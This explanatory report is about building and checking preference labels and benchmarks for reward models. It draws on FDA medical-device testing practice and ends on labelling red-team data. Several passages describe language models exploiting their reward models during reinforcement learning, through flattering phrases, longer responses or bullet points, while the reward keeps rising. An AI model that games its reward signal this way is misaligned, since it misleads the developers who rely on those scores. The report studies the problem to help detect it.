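Wu had each of the reward models trained on flipped labels choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen responses. The benefit of choosing among more responses shrank as more labels were flipped, and it disappeared when 50% were flipped. But every reward model gave its own choices higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement even if the chosen responses were no better.

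Accuracy on test pairs can also stay high while the trained model gets worse. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using extra labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. When the researchers flipped half of these labels, making them uninformative, one version of the method became slightly more accurate on test pairs, but its responses won less often.

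*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that, in simulated control tasks, a reward model trained on noisy preferences could be closer to the true reward on its training data but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced. Adding more noisy preferences appeared to make performance worse, so it is risky to rely on calculations that assume labels are flipped at random. The problem was greatest when the data also contained irrelevant features that the reward model could learn to use.

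*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides more encouraging evidence. Its developers trained two language models with four reward models. The last two columns show the language models' average scores on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | Average on seven reward-model benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | not applicable | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
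| Earlier Skywork, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New Skywork, 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New Skywork, 8 billion | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models produced better language models in both columns, unlike in Nvidia's experiment, where the most accurate reward model on one benchmark produced the weakest language model. The differences in accuracy are larger here, and averaging seven benchmarks gives a steadier measure. But we can't tell how much of the gains came from cleaner labels, because the new reward models also had far more data.

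### More pairs or more labels?

A developer with a fixed budget can buy one label for each of many pairs or several labels for each of fewer pairs. Suppose the budget covers 3,000 labels from annotators who are each right 75% of the time. Three independent labels per pair give a majority that is right 84% of the time, but for only 1,000 pairs. The number of pairs multiplied by (1 − 2f)² gives a rough measure of the information in each dataset:

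One label per pair: 3,000 × 0.50² = 750

Three labels per pair: 1,000 × 0.6875² ≈ 473

Single labels are better value if new pairs cost nothing to produce. Pairs can be expensive, though, if someone has to write the prompt or two AI agents have to work for an hour on the responses. Once producing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labelling it, three labels per pair are better value. They also let the developer measure agreement and estimate each annotator's error rate, which single labels don't.

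Adding more pairs also soon brings smaller improvements. On Aouad and colleagues' curve, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons accounts for about a tenth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000. Shen and colleagues found that larger datasets often didn't help on RewardBench, and that 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset could beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Developers should therefore check that the pairs resemble the model's intended use before buying more.

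In theory, clear preferences also make the same amount of data more useful. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on regret, the reward lost when a reward model's top choice isn't truly the best. As the model's error shrinks, this limit falls faster if the best response usually wins clearly. If the squared error fell by a factor of 1,000, the limit would fall by a factor of 10 with no guarantee of clear wins, and by almost 1,000 in the most favourable case.

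The condition concerns how far the best response is ahead of its alternatives, which depends mostly on the task, so it doesn't mean a developer should buy only easy pairs. Shen and colleagues tried selecting pairs with dissimilar responses, and this made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

### A small trusted set and a large cheap one

The remaining option is to label a small set carefully and use it to correct a much larger one, as Krause and colleagues did when they tuned software on a few thousand adjudicated retinal photographs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* applies this idea to 40 million preference pairs, most of them from public datasets.

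Human annotators first verify a small set of pairs. For each new pair, the system finds similar pairs that people have already labelled and shows them to several AI judges as examples. It looks especially for pairs like those the current reward model gets wrong. After eight rounds, the developers train a separate reward model on only the human-verified labels. They then use this model, the best model so far and the AI judges to filter the remaining millions of pairs, keeping 26 million.

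The developers also ran the eight rounds without human guidance, using an early version of the data. Each score is an average across reward-model benchmarks.

| Labels after eight rounds | Without human guidance | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Filtered, with rejected labels flipped and put back | 74.5 | 83.0 |

The reward model trained on the original, unfiltered labels scored 72.2. AI filtering alone achieved only part of the possible improvement, and adding 12 million unfiltered pairs barely improved the score. A model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had nearly nine times as many parameters.

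In another experiment, the human labels were more useful when annotators followed a fuller protocol. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points. Adding a description of the task and what a good response should do increased the gain to 1.1 points. The full protocol, which required annotators to search the web for facts and have an AI run any code, increased it to 3.2. The three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points at the start, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

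People therefore contributed most when they had information the responses didn't contain, much as a radiologist learns more from a biopsy than from another look at the scan. The annotators could also consult AI assistants, which may explain some of the gain. Careful labelling doesn't guarantee a better dataset, either. A reward model trained on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2, compared with 68.7 for one trained on a public mixture of mostly AI-labelled preferences. The datasets differ in size and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality.

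The human labelling was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and a cost of $8,000 to $84,000, not counting the developers' own unpaid labelling. At the developers' planning prices, $50,000 could cover 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each, 300,000 guided AI labels at 5 cents each, and automatic filtering of a million pairs at 1 cent each.

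### Measuring the cheap labels' bias

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the trusted set differently, to measure how an AI "teacher" differs from people. Both label a small random sample, and the teacher alone labels everything else. Suppose the teacher prefers the longer response in 70% of all pairs, and on a sample of 1,000 pairs it does so 12 percentage points more often than people do. Subtracting 12 points from 70% gives an estimate that people would prefer the longer response in 58% of pairs across the dataset.

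The method makes this kind of correction to each training step. It calculates the step for the sample twice, once from the human labels and once from the teacher's labels. The difference estimates the teacher's bias, and the method uses it to adjust the step calculated from the large set.

A full correction removes the bias on average but adds the random error of a small sample. If the teacher is nearly right, that error can do more harm than the bias. Frankel and colleagues therefore correct only partly. With unlimited cheap labels, the ideal strength of the correction is:

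a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variation in the human-based steps that the teacher's labels can't predict. If B² is 1 and S is 100, the method should apply half of the correction with 100 human labels and 90% of it with 900. As training proceeds, the method estimates how much of the correction to apply.

The researchers tested the method on 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the human labels on 5% of the training pairs and replaced the rest with labels from weaker models. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

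| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

These teachers' mistakes were systematic, unlike random label flips, and often involved length or formatting. Pooling all the labels helped with a good teacher but hurt with a poor one. Partial correction performed best in every comparison.

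The size of its advantage is less certain. Partial correction gained five points from a teacher with randomly set scores, which should contain no information about preferences. The results with simulated flips are also hard to reconcile, because Frankel and colleagues report 77% accuracy with 1% human labels and 20% flips, but only about 68% in a separate test of the method's settings, which was easier, with 5% human labels and 10% flips. In that test, the automatically chosen correction came within about a point of the best fixed one.

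The benefit carried over to language models. In a test on school mathematics, a program checked the answers to a small share of the problems and a noisy reward model scored the rest. With 5% of problems checked, the trained model solved 72.1% of new problems, 1.5 to 2 points more than with full correction. With 30% checked, it solved 75.2%.

The correction can find only biases that the trusted labels don't share. If the people who label the small set also believe confident falsehoods, their labels will barely differ from the teacher's and the method won't correct the bias. Medicine's more expensive practices, such as specialist truthers and adjudication, would therefore do the most good in the small set. That set also has to be a random sample. The human labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* over-represent pairs that were difficult for the reward model, which is useful for training but would distort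 an estimate of the bias in the whole dataset.

### Can better training replace careful labels?

If label errors are random, a developer may not need to prevent them. When the flip rate f is known, training can correct for it with the formula already used for inattentive annotators, setting the attentiveness score η to 1 − 2f. In the first example, this corrects the observed 74% to 90%, since (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, and restores the full reward gap. The correction requires no relabelling, but the reward model still needs more pairs than it would with clean labels.

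Other methods detect individual wrong labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compare each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts and ignore the labels that fit worst. Their method works best when the share of labels it ignores is close to the share that are wrong. On three datasets with simulated label flips, it reduced the average squared error by 24%, 11% and 36% compared with ordinary training. All 15 earlier methods they tested also helped.

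Language models trained with the resulting reward model were also somewhat safer. On one set of harmful requests, a Qwen model's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745, and a Llama model's from 0.953 to 0.965. These results make it hard to justify paying much to eliminate occasional careless clicks. However, the method judged similarity using a reward model that other researchers had trained on preferences, which may have made wrong labels easier to spot.

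Automatic methods can also count disagreement as error. If 74% of users really prefer A and nobody has mislabelled anything, correcting for an assumed 20% flip rate would wrongly raise that figure to 90%. Pan and colleagues used a standard tool for finding suspect labels and estimated that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were noisy. If that many labels were wrong at random, no reward model could be expected to match more than 61% of held-out labels. Wu's smaller model exceeded 61% even after an extra 30% of labels were flipped, so many of the suspect labels were probably close calls or reasonable minority views.

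Shared bias is a more serious problem, because these methods flag labels that conflict with the labels on similar pairs. In the earlier example, 70% of labels favour the confident falsehood, so the methods would tend to flag the 30% that are correct. If a filter removed those, every label left to train the reward model would favour the falsehood. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work poorly when errors resemble the systematic patterns in correct labels.

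A developer would need outside information to discover this, because filtering the original dataset could not reveal it. For example, experts could fact-check a random sample of 200 pairs that each contain a confident answer and a cautious one. If the experts chose the confident answer in 30% of pairs, but it was labelled as better in 70% of them, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance.

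## Building a test set for reward models

Before paying for more careful labels, a developer needs a way to test whether those labels produce a better reward model. Most developers measure the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of response pairs with a reference label for each. Wrong labels in a benchmark can hide a real improvement or suggest a false one. Even a benchmark with perfect labels loses its value if developers tune their reward models to its pairs.

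### Keeping the test independent

Medical software companies have a reason to reuse test cases, since scans with a reliable reference standard are expensive. The FDA discourages them from testing retrained software on old cases, but its guidance sets out safeguards for companies that want to reuse some anyway. The table combines these safeguards with the FDA's general recommendations for tests.

| FDA recommendation | Reason | Equivalent for a reward-model benchmark |
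|---|---|---|
| Truthers don't serve as readers | A reader's score would depend partly on their own opinion | Whoever labels the test, human or AI, doesn't label the training data or take the test |
| The company fixes the software and the scoring method before the test | It could otherwise pick whichever method gave the best result | Fix the prompt, the treatment of ties and the weight of each subject in advance |
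| A "firewall" keeps developers from seeing the cases, and they receive only summary results | They could tune the software to those cases, even without meaning to | Keep the pairs and labels private and return only summary scores |
| A log records who used the data, the test conditions and the results | It shows how many attempts came before the reported one | Publish the number of versions tested |
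| Each case has a small fixed limit on reuse, and the company draws cases at random from a growing collection | Even summary results gradually reveal which changes suit those cases | Retire pairs after a few uses and add new ones |
| Readers wait at least four weeks before judging the same cases again | They may remember their earlier answers | Annotators who judge a pair twice wait as long |

The four-week rule is meant to keep people from remembering their earlier answers. A reward model retains nothing about a pair unless someone trains it on that pair, so the wait matters only when people judge the same pairs twice. The ten chatbot users who repeated 68% of their choices came back after three days. Some may have remembered their first answers, in which case their real consistency was below 68%. The FDA recommends that a company proposing a gap shorter than four weeks provide data to support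 it.

Independence also depends on how a developer divides the data. *A Regulatory Science Perspective on Performance Assessment of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Chen, Krainak and colleagues, 2023) warns against putting different slices of one patient's scan in both the training set and the test set. In preference data, the prompt corresponds to the patient, so all pairs that share a prompt should go in the same set. Chen and colleagues also recommend collecting test cases from other hospitals, because a random split of one collection leaves both sets with the same peculiarities. A random tenth of HelpSteer3-Preference, for instance, would come from the same two vendors and 17 language models as the rest, so a reward model that had learned one vendor's habits would do well on it.

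If a company reuses test cases, the FDA asks it to report results on the old and new cases separately. If a reward model scored 92% on old pairs and 84% on new pairs of the same kind, part of the higher score would probably be due to tuning to the old pairs.

### What happened to RewardBench

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, had few of these protections. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 helped decide which response counts as correct for some of its harder chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 picks the wrong response for 10% of those prompts, a reward model that copies GPT-4 exactly will score 100% on them, while one that always makes the right choice will score 90%.

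They also found that the formatting revealed some answers. In the mathematics pairs, the correct responses put the final result in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after a heading that read "# Answer". A reward model could get these pairs right without doing any mathematics. Secrecy wouldn't solve this, because a reward model can learn from its own training data to score boxed answers higher. The maker of a benchmark can look for such clues by checking how well a program does when given only the formatting or length of each response.

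RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, and the answers are available to anyone. Its public leaderboard had more than 150 entries when Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, so developers had used the same pairs at least 150 times. The best scores passed 95%, leaving little room to measure further progress.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to replace the original RewardBench, mostly using previously unreleased user prompts. They checked that these prompts didn't overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark. Much of that drop could reflect harder questions, and models must also pick the best of four responses instead of two. But scores on the two benchmarks were less closely correlated for other developers' reward models than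 for those Malik and colleagues had trained. Tuning models to the original benchmark would produce this pattern.

A developer can overfit a test without looking at its answers. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a reward model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 1,000 pairs. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will score about 82.4% on average, by luck. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A log of every attempt would show readers that the team had tried 19 other versions.

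RewardBench 2 has a milder form of this problem. For language models that act as judges, Malik and colleagues tried two ways of asking for a verdict and reported the better result for each model. If the two ways were equally good, picking the better result would raise a judge's score by up to about 0.6 points, more than the gap between fourth and fifth place. Reward models that output a number were evaluated only once.

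### Dropping the disputed pairs

A secret test set can still be too easy. Spectrum bias occurs when the cases in a study don't cover the full range of patients the software will be used on. If a study of lung software included only healthy people and people with large tumours, the software would seem more accurate than it would be in a clinic. Preference benchmarks can have the same bias when their makers remove pairs with conflicting labels.

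Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, collected about 30 language models' responses to Chinese legal questions. Fixed rules or an AI judge scored each response against a rubric written by legal annotators. The researchers then formed pairs in which the winner scored at least 10% higher and ranked in the top half of the responses. An annotator checked each pair, and the benchmark kept only the 1,331 where the annotator agreed with the automatic preference.

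This also removes pairs where the annotator was right and the automatic scorer was wrong, so the scorer would get 100% on the finished test, and a reward model that makes similar mistakes would get an inflated score too. The FDA advises against adding cases to a test based on how the device performs on them, for much the same reason.

Annotators agreed with the automatic preference about 80% of the time in a check of 5% of the pairs. Suppose a filter like this one drops 200 of 1,000 pairs, and that careful experts could find the right answer to all of them:

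| Reward model | Accuracy on 800 agreed pairs | Accuracy on 200 disputed pairs | Accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 88.0% |
| B | 93% | 80% | 90.4% |

The filtered test would rank A first, although B is better overall. Chen, Krainak and colleagues describe a safer way to shorten a test, which is to leave out cases that are trivial for both methods being compared. This changes both scores but may preserve the gap between them and their order. Removing disputed cases is riskier because two good reward models are most likely to differ on those cases.

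Because this benchmark requires winners to rank in the top half, it also doesn't test whether a reward model can tell a poor answer from a worse one. A language model may answer a difficult legal question badly every time, and training would then depend on that ability.

Filtering doesn't guarantee clear labels either. When two people independently judged pairs in the same check, they agreed on 79% of them, or 84% excluding ties. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the reference labels on 87% of all the pairs. Because scores are already this close to human agreement, a further gain of two points might reflect better legal judgment or closer imitation of the particular people who labelled the test.

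Another legal benchmark from 2026 has the same name. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to label responses to 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They discarded ties, which reduced 3,600 comparisons to 1,220 pairs. Labels from other AI judges preserved 91.7% of the preferences and reversed 1.2%, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. But the judges could all misunderstand the law in the same way, and the reference labels didn't come from lawyers.

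A benchmark could keep pairs that annotators disagree on and report them separately, with adjudicated labels for questions of fact and the split in annotators' votes for questions of taste.

### Two ways of checking the labels

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges can tell how well a response follows instructions, such as a word limit or a requested tone. They hired 22 college students who had passed a proficiency test. If a program could not check a requirement, two of the students independently decided whether each response met it. A third person made spot checks, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached consensus. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for the first judgments and 0.87 in a later round of checking.

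The labels for pairs follow from these judgments. One response beats another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. If response A has the right length but the wrong tone, and B has the right tone but the wrong length, the pair gets no preference label, so no one has to decide whether tone matters more than length.

Two annotators then reviewed every remaining pair, and the researchers kept the 71.2% that both considered correct. They told the annotators to remove ambiguous pairs, including those where the losing response was better written. The test therefore measures instruction-following well but contains few of the trade-offs that arise in a reward model's ordinary use.

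For the human baseline, Wen and colleagues followed the FDA's first rule and used people who had not helped build the test. These people's rankings of the responses correlated at 0.755 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.609 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best AI judge.

The makers of RewardBench 2 used different checks for each subject:

| What the prompts test | Number | How Malik and colleagues checked the answers |
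|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Two AI judges had to agree, and people made spot checks |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Programs tested the responses, and people checked every example |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote suggested the answer, and people checked every example |
| Safety | 450 | An AI judge applied rubrics, and people checked every example |
| Staying on topic | 495 | People checked the method for producing bad responses, but not each response |
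| Questions with several right answers | 102 | People wrote and checked the examples with help from AI |

People individually checked 895 of the 1,865 prompts, or 48%. The overall score gives each subject equal weight, so the two subjects without full checks determine a third of it. Using two AI judges to check factual accuracy has the same weakness as the legal filter, because it drops facts the judges disagree on and keeps any mistake they share.

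The questions with several right answers are a good way to test cases where no single response is best. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above "brown". Malik and colleagues test whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

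RewardBench 2 avoids setting answers by preference alone because preferences are subjective. A high score is therefore evidence that a reward model recognizes errors and unsafe responses, but not that it predicts which style users like. That score may also not carry over to other tests. The top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, had a correlation of only 0.133 with the reference rankings in IF-RewardBench.

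### Wrong test labels hide progress

Suppose a reward model makes the right choice on 90% of pairs, but 20% of the test labels are randomly wrong. It scores a point when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score only 80%. If a better labelling process then raises a reward model's true accuracy from 90% to 92%, its measured accuracy rises from 74% to 75.2%, a gain of 1.2 points instead of two, which a small test could easily miss. As in training, random errors only shrink the gap between two reward models, whereas systematic errors, such as a preference for longer responses, can put the wrong model ahead.

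### How many pairs?

Test sets also need to be large enough to distinguish reward models with similar accuracy. Suppose model B alone is right on 6% of pairs and model A alone is right on 4%. B is two percentage points more accurate, but only these 10% of pairs help show which model is better, since on the other 90% both are right or both are wrong.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a developer needs approximately:

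n = 2.8² × (d − g²) / g²

Here d is the share of pairs on which the models differ in correctness, and g is the gap in accuracy. With d = 0.10 and g = 0.02, n is about 1,950 pairs. If 20% of the test labels are randomly wrong, the models still differ on 10% of pairs, but the measured gap falls to 1.2 points and the developer needs about 5,400 pairs. Testing both models on the same pairs greatly reduces the number needed. If each model had a different test set, and their true accuracies were 90% and 92%, each set would need about 3,200 pairs.

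By the same formula, RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs, could detect a gap of about 1.6 points, and Huang and colleagues' benchmark, with 1,331 pairs, could detect a gap of about 2.4 points. Franzone and colleagues kept 156 pairs for their final test, which could reliably detect only gaps of about seven points or more. Scores for single subjects can be just as imprecise. For example, RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts on precise instructions.

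The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. IF-RewardBench has 9,145 preferences but only 842 sets of instructions, or about 11 preferences per set. An error in interpreting one set of instructions may make a reward model wrong on many of the preferences from that set. With a correlation of just 0.1 between results from the same set, the 9,145 preferences would provide about as much information as 4,600 independent ones.

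Small tests are a problem for comparisons of language models too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analysed large collections of human preferences and found that most comparisons would need far more judgments than researchers usually collect. An inconclusive result therefore often means that the study was too small, not that the models were equally good. Carefully selected benchmarks reduced the variation between prompts by a factor of 1.5 and produced larger gaps between models, which makes differences easier to detect. But if the selection removes difficult or ambiguous prompts, the measured difference may not match what users would experience.

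### How many annotators?

The 2,000-pair calculation assumes the reference labels are fixed, but another group of annotators might prefer different responses. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test software with doctors who read the images, because the result depends on which doctors took part as well as which patients.

The FDA recommends a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several readers judge many cases with and without the software. The analysis should allow for variation among both readers and cases. In a fully crossed version, every reader judges every case. For a preference test in which every annotator labels every pair, the variance of a reward model's average agreement with them is:

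variance = Va/A + Vp/P + Vap/(A × P)

A is the number of annotators and P the number of pairs. Va measures how much the reward model's agreement varies across annotators, and Vp how much it varies across pairs. Vap covers the interaction between annotator and pair, such as one annotator's unusual dislike of one response, and any remaining random error.

More pairs reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. Suppose the reward model agrees with annotators 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five points between annotators. Va is then 0.0025. If Vp is 0.08 and Vap is 0.105, the standard error is:

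| Annotators | Pairs | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all labelling every pair | 500 | 2,500 | 2.6 points |
| 5, all labelling every pair | 5,000 | 25,000 | 2.3 points |
| 20, all labelling every pair | 500 | 10,000 | 1.7 points |
| 50, each labelling 50 different pairs | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.1 points |

With five annotators, the standard error can't fall below 2.2 points, however many pairs they label. The last row costs no more in labels than the first but is more than twice as precise, because it samples more people and more pairs. (Each label there comes from a different pair, so both Vp and Vap are divided by 2,500.)

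The FDA notes that a fully crossed design, in which every reader reads every case, has the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. That suits medicine, where confirming a diagnosis may require a biopsy. Preference pairs are often cheap to produce, so a developer who wants one overall figure should usually divide them among many annotators. Some pairs would still need more than one annotator to measure how much they disagree.

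The same formula applies to the gap between two reward models' scores if the three components describe variation in that gap. Annotators who are harder to predict lower both models' scores, so most of their effect on the gap cancels out. The remaining effect comes from any tendency for some annotators to favour model A's choices and others to favour model B's. The statistical model in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* includes a separate term for this tendency. In an example from *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, doubling the number of cases halved the error variance but did not change the variation between readers or the differences in how they responded to the two tests.

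Several studies suggest that preference projects use too few people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that one person's ratings of text responses had a reliability of only 0.241, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging four people's ratings would raise this to about 0.56, and nine people's to 0.74. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, for one measure on DICES, a collection of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items. An analysis that treats each rating as coming from a new person can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

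Training has a similar limit. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) showed that reward models that adapt to individual people still have some error when the number of raters is fixed, even with unlimited examples from each rater.

### The test stays still but the language model moves

A medical company normally tests a fixed version of its software on the kinds of patients it will be used for, and their anatomy doesn't change in response to the software's output. When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, however, the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses unlike any in the test set.

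Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a flattering phrase that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. A test of 2,000 pairs would include about four such responses, so the fault could lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. If the developer uses the reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, the phrase will appear in about 6% of the chosen ones, and if it chooses from 1,000, in 63%. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common at every step, so the phrase could eventually appear in nearly all of them, even though the reward model and its benchmark score would not have changed.

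A reward model's performance is easier to predict when it is used to choose among a fixed model's responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from the same language model. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses across seven other tests. Wen and colleagues found that IF-RewardBench predicted how well 15 judges would choose among eight responses to new prompts, and did so better than earlier instruction-following benchmarks.

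Reinforcement learning gave a less encouraging result. Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 reward models. Benchmark scores could roughly identify the weakest ones, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. Performance also fell when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than the language model. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training method of a successful reward model instead of using the model itself.

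In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a more dramatic failure. They compared two reward models that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, and used each to train the same language model.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on a third benchmark, PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
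| Right verdicts on HelpSteer3 with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Quality of the language model during training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both cases, with no sign of the collapse. RRM-32B more often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. A language model can exploit such a reward model by adding bullet points without sympathy.

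Across the reward models in this study, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained language model at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which also required sound reasons, correlated with it at above 0.92. But the low figures are due in large part to RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models with published results, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with final quality at 0.81, and the stricter score at 0.90. Accuracy was therefore usually a reasonable guide, but it did not predict that training with RRM-32B would fail badly.

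The stricter score also breaks the rule that truthers shouldn't be readers. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, judged whether other models' explanations matched them, and then took the test itself. It had the lowest rate of unsound reasons on all three benchmarks. Using a second judge from another company, or reference explanations written by people, would show how much of that lead is real.

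*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.26 for choosing among responses and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and that two other benchmarks did worse. But the reported values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models. With so few, any correlation below about 0.89 could be due to chance, so these figures aren't evidence that benchmarks fail to predict quality. In the Skywork experiment, by contrast, the language models trained with the four reward models ranked in the same order as the reward models' benchmark scores.

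One difficulty is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes do little harm in training and some even help. If a reward model misranks two bad responses that the language model almost never writes, the error hardly matters. The paper's alternative metric gives more weight to harmful mistakes. It usually predicted the trained model's quality better than accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

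The size of the reward model may also matter. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation affects the outcome more than its RewardBench score does.

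A developer can look directly for exploitation of the reward model by testing it on what the language model writes during training. At several stages, the developer could collect new pairs of responses and have annotators label them without seeing the rewards. About 250 pairs per stage would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75%. The pairs should include some of the highest-scoring responses, because exploitation will appear there first.

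## Labelling red-team data

Ordinary conversations rarely contain serious failures, so developers who want examples usually have to provoke them. In red-teaming, people or programs play hostile users and try to make a language model behave harmfully. Developers can then use the conversations to train a reward model to give harmful responses low scores, or to test whether a safety measure works.

A useful record contains the whole conversation, the model version and the instructions the red-teamer received. It also includes the rule the red-teamer wanted the model to break and the policy version that rule came from, since the developer may later change the rule. Somebody then has to label what the model did. Many projects ask only whether the attack succeeded, which combines several questions.

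### Three questions about one response

Suppose a user asks how to make a dangerous chemical, and the model confidently gives instructions that don't work. The response breaks the developer's policy, and it would cause severe harm if the instructions worked. Suppose another model encourages a user to stop taking heart medicine. That response could kill the user, but it breaks no written rule because the developer's policy covers only weapons and crime.

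| Question | Who should answer it | What can settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the response break a stated policy? | Annotators trained on the policy | A decision by the policy's owner, who can also rewrite an unclear rule |
| How severe is the harm? | People who know the harm, such as clinicians or members of an insulted group | A scale with examples at each level, or else a record of every rating |
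| Would the content work in practice? | A specialist, such as a chemist or security engineer | A check by a second specialist |

A developer training a model to refuse may care most about whether a response violates policy, because a model that gives useless instructions today may give accurate ones after its next upgrade. To estimate how dangerous the current model is, the developer also needs to know whether the instructions work. Readers of a public dataset could use this second label to find working instructions, so the developer should store it separately.

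Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then ran eight automatic evaluators on 1,040 responses from two language models. One of the researchers had labelled the same responses, and by those labels attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against one model and 5.0% against the other. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator's results showed the first model as more vulnerable and another's showed the second, although the human labels showed little difference between the two.

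Some evaluators made mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. Others judged different things. When one model was asked for fake news, it wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody. The cut-off also changed the results. One evaluator scored harm from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted but 1.3% when only 5s did. A dataset should therefore keep the original scores.

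The human annotator's rule also varied by subject. For weapons and hacking, a response counted if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm. The annotator could judge whether code would run, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. An "I can't tell" option would keep guesses out of the labels and show which responses need a specialist.

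### What crowdworkers could agree on

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early large collection from Anthropic of 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers. About 50 of them produced 80% of the attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, which created a preference pair. After the last turn, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

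The pairs record which response was worse, but not whether either was unacceptable. Workers had to call one response more harmful even when both were harmless. A separate label marking each response as acceptable or unacceptable would distinguish pairs of dangerous answers from pairs of safe ones.

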